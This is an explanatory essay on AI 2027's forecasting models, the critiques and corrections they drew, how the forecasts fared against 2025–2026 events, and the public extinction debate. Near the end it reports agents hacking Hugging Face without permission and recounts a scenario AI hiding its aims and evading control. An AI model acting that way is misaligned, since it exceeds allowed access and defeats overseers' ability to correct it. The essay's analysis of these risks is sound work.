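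The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has tested human experts. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then how long it would take to close each gap between the benchmark and real work. One gap is working without ready-made tests that show whether the code is right. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland estimated that closing this gap would take 6 months, Jurkovic 3, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch about 18.

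| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the second row, the same method gave dates five years apart depending on who supplied the guesses. Lifland's 80 per cent range using this method ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent on the same page conceded that chess had once seemed to require general intelligence, but argued that earlier tests had been more obviously far from real programming. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which explains FutureSearch's later dates, adds that working inside a model makes it hard to consider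 every factor.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long the steps after the superhuman coder would take. It divides the time human researchers would need with a fixed supply of chips by how much AI would speed them up.

| From | To | Human researchers alone | Speed-up at the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI equal to the best researcher, but faster | 4 years, or none if the coder is already that good | 5 to 25 times |
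| That researcher | AI vastly better than any human researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| That better researcher | Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

About 118 years of human research would thus fit into roughly one year. If every speed-up were half as large, the same work would take about two years, so the speed-ups, which were estimated by judgment, matter as much as the simulation. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks by assuming that the coder would make programming about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

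The last row is extremely uncertain, with an 80 per cent range for the human time of 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the simulation's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. The story puts superintelligence in December 2027, four months before this median, and also puts the coder before Lifland's median on both methods. The chance that both steps happen that early is lower than the chance for either step considered separately.

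### A worked example

The effect of the doubling time is easy to calculate. The example starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes at its release in late February 2025 and ends at one working month, which is 167 hours if a working year has 2,000. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 × 60 ÷ 15) = log₂(668) ≈ 9.4

Lifland and Jurkovic set out the three rates below in their supplement, taking the evidence for all three from METR's March 2025 report on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

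| Time per doubling | Basis | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | METR's trend at 80 per cent success, 2019–2025 | January 2031 |
| 4.5 months | Lifland and Jurkovic's compromise between several METR trends | August 2028 |
| 3.5 months | METR's trend since 2024, from few data points | November 2027 |

These dates extend a trend and are not forecasts. They leave out anything that might speed up or slow down research, and a model that could do month-long test tasks might still fail at a company's real work. But the choice between a long record of steady progress and a short record of fast progress moves the date by more than three years. The assumed quantity of smoke had a similar influence on the nuclear winter calculation.

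### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long examination of AI 2027's model and code. Titotal objected that AI 2027 attached a weak model to a compelling story and presented it as rigorous research, and that people were basing life decisions on it. Titotal did not object to speculative stories or rough models in themselves.

The main target was a curve that grows faster than an exponential. Lifland gave this curve a 45 per cent chance of being right and Jurkovic 40 per cent. On the curve, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time for *n* doublings is

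4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a particular day, less than four years after the start. The following dates use the same starting point as the worked example.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | August 2028 | July 2027 |
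| Ten working years | April 2031 | March 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | November 2028 |

Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. A disagreement of that size matters a great deal on the ordinary exponential but much less on the faster curve. Titotal pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on the date when the faster curve becomes infinite, so the date is the same whether a model can initially manage 15 nanoseconds of work or 15 minutes.

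Titotal found little support for the curve, though its strong consequences called for strong support. The supplement argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that METR's trend had recently steepened. Titotal answered that AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than long ones, and that the steepening could equally be a temporary jump or a new, faster exponential.

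Titotal also criticised how the model handled uncertainty. The code drew most inputs at random from a range, but it fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the reduction at 10 per cent. The reduction was one of the most influential inputs, so fixing it made the spread of dates too narrow in those runs.

To test the fit to past data, titotal ran the model backwards from 2025. With typical inputs, the faster curve matched METR's earlier measurements poorly. The model also implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times its speed without help from AI, which makes no sense and contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had been speeding up the relevant work by 3 to 30 per cent.

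The presentation also had problems. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen separately. The fit also assumed that scores would level off near 2.0, well above the 1.5 that counted as matching the best humans. If scores levelled off at 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. Members of the team had shared the graph of time horizons on the *AI 2027* site as a test of the forecast, but it did not come from either of the models.

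titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030, while the other reached only a few months by then. There were too few measurements to tell which was right.

### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* is the fullest answer and gives their views as of early December 2025. They rejected most of the criticisms but admitted several errors, one of them serious.

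The serious error was in calculating how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that research would run at 1.1 times normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. The code used the geometric mean of these two numbers as the speed at the halfway point. He had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speeds, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1.

In the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. As intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

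The published model therefore had research running more than 60 per cent too fast at the halfway point. Correcting this moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder about nine months later. It also removed the impossible speeds below 1 and made the faster curve fit the past much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response* attributes much of that fit to luck, since nobody had tested it before publication.

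Lifland's median on the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after a round of corrections. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted most of them, and the team added a few of its own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. That is a large change for a forecast with 2027 in its title, though a 30 per cent chance would still be alarming if it were right.

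The group paid each critic $500. It also apologised for the graph, which contained a separate error, and said it had added the RE-Bench step partly because it was short of time. In December it attached a statement to the supplement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The statement should have been there in April. However, the original supplement gave ranges extending past 2050 and put FutureSearch's median of 2032 near the top, so a careful reader could already see how uncertain the dates were.

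Lifland stood by the faster curve and said he should have given it a probability of more than 45 per cent. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If researchers can build such an AI with finite computing power, the curve must at some point rise faster than any exponential. Lifland added that very long tasks depend heavily on planning and on noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another.

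This is a good argument that the curve will eventually bend, but it does not show when. Lifland's coding experience suggested that the bend would become substantial at tasks lasting weeks or months, but his model applied it from 15 minutes onward. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what they implied, he found that his formula was too aggressive for short tasks. He kept it because he could not find a better formula that was as simple.

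Lifland replied to the 15-nanosecond example that a much weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve to later dates. This answers the example, but the required horizon, on which the two forecasters disagreed, still has little effect on the faster curve.

The two sides also disagreed about what such models are for. Titotal thought people should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and not rely on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed about the plans but argued that nobody can avoid having a view on how soon AI will advance. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school, for example, implicitly assumes something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work. They thought even a poor explicit model was better than intuition alone, because other people can at least find its mistakes. The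 group had published its code along with the scenario, which gave critics much more to check than the TTAPS paper had, and titotal found the errors within about two months.

### The model of December 2025

Lifland had already revised his inputs in May 2025, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. At the end of the year the group replaced both methods with a single new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In its three stages, AI first takes over coding, then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself without human help.

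The new model still relies on METR's time horizons, but it ties their growth to inputs such as computing power instead of the passage of time. If the supply of chips or staff grows more slowly, so does the time horizon. The new model uses the faster curve and, with Lifland's median inputs, predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. When he used that curve in the old model, it gave January 2027. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference.

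| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the superhuman coder, partly because improvements become harder to find | About 2 years later |
| New inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments also need computing power | About 1 year later |

The group says that these improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The original dates therefore depended heavily on how the model worked, as well as on METR's measurements. All four changes made the date later, whereas the TTAPS group's revisions had gone in both directions. People who forget obstacles will usually predict early dates even if they are trying to be accurate, so this pattern does not show that anyone exaggerated. Lifland had allowed for such omissions in April 2025, when his personal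 median was later than either model's.

An intelligence explosion is also less certain in the new model. In the old one, once AI could do all the research, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took six months, any number of doublings would take no more than 20 months (6 ÷ 0.3). In the new model's median case, with better research taste alone, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last, so the tenth would take about 31 months. More computing power could still speed up research. In 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17 per cent they did so at least as quickly as in the old model.

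The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo wrote that he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. When he replaced the faster curve with an ordinary exponential, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

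METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the faster-than-exponential curve, the assumption titotal criticised most, and does not treat research taste as a separate skill. It still predicts a date in the early 2030s, which suggests that such a date does not depend on that curve. The model does not try to predict the rapid steps from automated research to superintelligence, so it gives no support to that part of the AI 2027 forecast.

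### *AI 2040*

According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, the same group published a second large scenario on 9 July 2026, with a 90-page PDF edition. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and says it is the least bad plan it knows of, and plausible enough to aim for.

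*AI 2027* described itself as a forecast, not a recommendation, while *AI 2040* recommends a plan. Because the two are separate documents, readers can accept the group's forecasts and still reject its plan or prefer another. Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article made this harder by combining forecast and recommendation.

One reader commenting on the announcement objected that *AI 2040* assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the race with China by 2028. The reader also thought that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. The objection, if right, makes the plan less practical but does not show that it failed as a forecast. Events could, however, contradict its prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did not intervene.

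## AI forecasts checked against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

### The group grades itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each numerical prediction by how fast events moved relative to the scenario. A score of 1 means events kept pace, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. In a simplified calculation, the rise took six months instead of two, which is a third of the predicted pace.

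The overall figure was 58 to 66 per cent when averaged by category. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the category average, though it was lower, because they thought it was the better indicator.

The individual results varied a lot. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph the group had shared. AI's estimated speed-up of research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the group had decided its estimate for early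 2025 was too high.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace now looked more like 75 per cent, and in August the group put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of that rise may come from a change in what they counted. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) dropped the expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. They also recorded a clear miss on the scenario's prediction that China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026.

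The choice between these figures moves the later dates by about a year. *AI 2027* put superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that becomes 49 months, or May 2029, and at 90 per cent it becomes about 36 months, or spring 2028. Both dates assume that the early pace also applies to the much faster progress in the second half of the scenario.

A group that grades its own forecast can be too generous, especially about quantities outsiders cannot see, such as the size of training runs. Observer, reviewing the scenario in April 2026, agreed that AI agents had advanced quickly in coding and research while struggling to win over consumers. In October, Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI forecasts since before *AI 2027* appeared, called it one of the most accurate. But both relied on the group's grading for the overall pace, so neither checks that pace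 independently. The benchmark scores and revenues are public, so they can be checked without relying on the group.

### Later, then sooner

The group's expected dates moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
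| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In January, newspapers reported the first of these changes as a delay to the predicted catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described a delay of about three years.

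The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo had written that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But they exaggerated the change, because they compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians. The group complained about this in a clarification, which Longterm Wiki summarises. *Introducing AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander posted on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario came out, had already given Kokotajlo's median as 2028, so his view had moved by one to two years. The 2034 date probably came from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website then used by default. The reporters had some reason to describe a larger change, because the AI Futures Project had said that its new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one.

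The headline about destruction was the least fair part, because Kokotajlo had not delayed a date for human extinction. The December update gave no such date, as the Irish Examiner's own article acknowledged.

Within three months most of the change had reversed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. The three forecasters now expected time horizons to double every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the dates still depended partly on impressions of individual models.

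In August the group added two other ways of estimating the date, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second can be done by hand. Kokotajlo's central guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

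log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028

The starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic staff estimated their speed-up at about 4 on average, while a METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With a speed-up of 1.2, the extra speed starts at 0.2 and the same calculation gives May 2029. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was poor evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that their three methods gave similar dates, but the same three people had chosen the inputs for all of them.

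### METR's visit to Anthropic

The largest revision followed an outside investigation by METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, had access to internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

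Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

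METR's main measurement was that an index of test scores was growing 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI causes 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues reckon that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their model had given such a pace less than a 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive.

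That figure could easily be lower. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included other developers' models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under different methods of analysis. With 1.4, AI's contribution comes to about 1.3 times normal. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that this is the top of the range researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected for 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

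Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The TTAPS group's critics also complained of missing data, although in Anthropic's case an independent team had at least seen it.

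The group was right to take its model's failure seriously, but one of its new estimates is less convincing. The group reran the old model and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, which gave a median of February 2027. A model that made the observed pace so unlikely may also be wrong about what happens next. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

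By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to November 2027. By 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, was telling readers of Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The headlines showed the predicted catastrophe being put off in January and brought forward in November, but missed revisions in between, such as Kokotajlo's.

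The forecasts have also become harder to refute. Since August the group has given its dates assuming that development goes as fast as technically possible. That is sensible for informing a debate about slowing down, but if companies or governments do slow down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong, much as the absence of a nuclear war has left TTAPS untested.

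### Who was too fast and who too slow

Other forecasters mostly expected less progress than *AI 2027* predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with results. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Todd is on the panel and also scored his own answers.

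| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
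| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

According to Todd, the superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and the experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies somewhat overestimated it, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

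The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. If the proof holds, that is 28 years earlier than the median forecast, but formal validation could take years. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, had dismissed a July 2025 prediction of such progress as "pure fantasy".

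Todd has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His list also leans towards benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to score. Most of the cautious forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Observer thinks *AI 2027* placed the economic disruption too late, and cites unemployment of 5.7 per cent among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4 per cent overall. These figures alone do not show that AI caused the gap.

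Some forecasts of slow progress have not been refuted. Longterm Wiki carries a piece by FutureSearch, which had expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long to arrive as the other *AI 2027* forecasters predicted. Its median forecast of 2033 is still years away. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, told reporters in January that "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay complete social change. Faster benchmark progress does not refute him, because he was describing how quickly people and institutions adopt AI.

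*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the items measured, by perhaps 10 to 35 per cent overall, which gives some support to the claim of overstatement. But revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, and the cautious forecasters underestimated progress by more than the scenario overestimated it. If METR is right, AI's effect on research is now also ahead of what the scenario predicted.

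### The untested steps

The results so far concern what AI can do, how much customers pay for it and how much it helps researchers. The last comes closest to the intelligence explosion, but a doubled pace of research is not yet an explosion, because in an explosion the pace would keep rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

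Nothing has tested the scenario's later steps, in which AI escapes human control and kills nearly everyone. Someone who expects AI to change society gradually could also have predicted higher test scores and larger sales, so the scenario's correct predictions about these are weak evidence for its ending.

The best evidence about the later steps comes from AI agents that acted without permission in 2026. In the most prominent case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, published on 26 August. Such incidents show that capable agents sometimes take serious actions nobody asked for, outside the systems they are supposed to stay in, and that a leading company's safeguards can fail to stop them.

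These events do not show that the agents wanted power. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish its assigned task is dangerous, but *AI 2027* describes an AI with lasting aims of its own that hides them from its makers for months and can defeat their attempts to stop it. Investigators could study the Hugging Face agents afterwards, so people had not permanently lost control of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Better evidence for the scenario's later steps would be an AI that pursued the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks and kept doing so after its makers tried to train it out.

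## How AI scenarios were received in public

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

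The sceptic Gary Marcus noted in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that even Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read *AI 2027*. Press reports connected this with Vance's later appeal to Pope Leo XIV for international leadership on AI. Most think-tank reports get less attention than that, but it does not show that Vance changed his mind. Reagan, after all, took *The Day After* as support for the policy he already had.

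The scenario reached far more people as a video, which 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on problems such as AI risk, released on YouTube in July 2025. The organisation wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. It had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, and the video had 178,000 by the third day. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours watched by Christmas Eve, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports more than 10 million views by March. The video's direct costs were about $50,000, half of what the publicity campaign for nuclear winter cost in 1983, even before adjusting for inflation.

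Those hours come to a little over nine minutes per view, for a film of roughly half an hour, so many viewers probably left before the ending. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* in a single evening, and those who stayed to the end saw the same two hours.

Some of the scenario's qualifications disappeared in retelling, as Landau-Taylor complained. An article on two large Chinese platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, had a headline in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and in one of two endings the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. A viewer commenting on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* compared the video with environmentalists' warnings that everyone would die by 2030. The viewer felt dread and felt that "there's nothing I can do", and asked for later videos to suggest some action.

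### The extinction debate of September 2026

The risk of human extinction from AI became mainstream news in September 2026 because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, although a view may only mean that the post appeared on someone's screen. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

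Journalists then collected other people's estimates, which researchers call p(doom).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel prizewinner and AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" |
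| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |

The probabilities people give for AI "doom" do not all refer to the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. Sagan never gave a probability of extinction, but in 1983 he had a calculation, and Richard Small could dispute the fuel estimates that the TTAPS group used in it. Hubinger's 10 per cent, like the other probabilities researchers gave in 2026, did not come from a calculation, so critics had no inputs to dispute.

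Axios suggested that people inside a laboratory may use a 10 per cent risk as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had said it about the next generation of aircraft. The public's reaction is reasonable, because the number is alarming if Hubinger really believes it, whether or not anyone measured it. Treating it as a failure rate would be a mistake, since failure rates for aircraft come from millions of flights.

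Many people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The timing is a good reason to check what Anthropic's staff claim, but poor evidence that they don't believe it. Anthropic does gain if investors think its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its most important future product seems unlikely to help sell shares, especially when Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing to ban superintelligence. Hinton, Musk and others had been giving similar estimates for years.

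### Marcus on the power of a story

Marcus criticised *AI 2027* in 2025. He sympathised with its aim, since he thought people were too passive about AI and that the United States had passed almost no laws on its risks. But he called it fiction dressed up as science, of the kind Michael Crichton liked to write. Crichton had accused the nuclear winter scientists of replacing evidence with publicity.

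According to Marcus, the story persuades readers at the points where the forecast is weakest. The AIs progress from Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more capable than the last, but he found no real explanation of how anyone builds them. At the hardest technical steps, the story moves to politics. For example, readers learn that Agent-3 exists and is impressive by being told that the President's advisers have seen it in a briefing.

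He also mentioned an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically committed woman called Linda. Most people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a detail to a story can make it more believable even though it makes the story less probable.

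Marcus then tried to put a number on the whole scenario. He supposed that it needed eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, which he considered generous:

0.05⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion

Marcus's result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent chance he gave each step. If each of the eight steps had a 50 per cent chance, the result would be 0.4 per cent; at 80 per cent it would be 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent, 43 per cent. The steps are also not independent, because an AI that could do the work of the best researchers would make most of the later steps more likely. Marcus calculated the chance of this particular scenario, but a catastrophe could happen in other ways. Seitz's argument from forty coin tosses had similar problems.

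Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept the valid part of this argument. One reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that if each such shock has a 30 per cent chance, none of them belongs in the single most likely story, yet at least one will probably happen. With three independent shocks the probability is

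1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

A scenario made of the most likely event at each step will usually run too smoothly and therefore place events too early, even if its authors judge every step correctly. They can explain this in a note, but people remember the story rather than the note.

### The case for being specific

Kokotajlo defends writing a forecast one period at a time partly by citing the method's record. He told Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the team had worked this way "even though that meant we had to make a bunch of stuff up". His 2021 scenario, written the same way, had come closer to reality than he expected. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that someone who didn't know its date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That result is impressive, but it is one success, and people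 only went back to examine it because it had succeeded.

The better defence of detailed scenarios is that they give critics specific claims to dispute, which a one-sentence statement that AI might cause extinction does not. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company catches Agent-4 misbehaving and locks the memory that its copies share. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why an AI that could read the company's network traffic would let that happen. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be bad at office politics or might not hear of the decision in time, but he conceded that the objection might count against that ending.

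The team also offered to bet. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wagered that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate by April 2028 than the 2021 scenario. He loses $800 if he is wrong and wins $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89 per cent sure. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Most other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, which suggests that the story's hundreds of details contain fewer separate predictions than they seem to.

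The team also expected only 4 per cent of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polls, partly because companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret. That reason already looks doubtful, because in September 2026 laboratory staff were announcing their fears to millions of people.

None of this answers Marcus's other complaint, that frightening stories speed up the race they are meant to stop. He thinks *AI 2027* is free marketing for companies that want investors to believe superintelligence is near, and that its plot about China encourages hawks in both China and the United States. The critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* likewise thought the arms-race thriller overshadowed the safety message. Neither showed that an investor or official had reacted this way. The worry is still plausible, because Reagan used the nuclear winter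 theory to justify missile defence and the Pentagon used it to justify its arms build-up.

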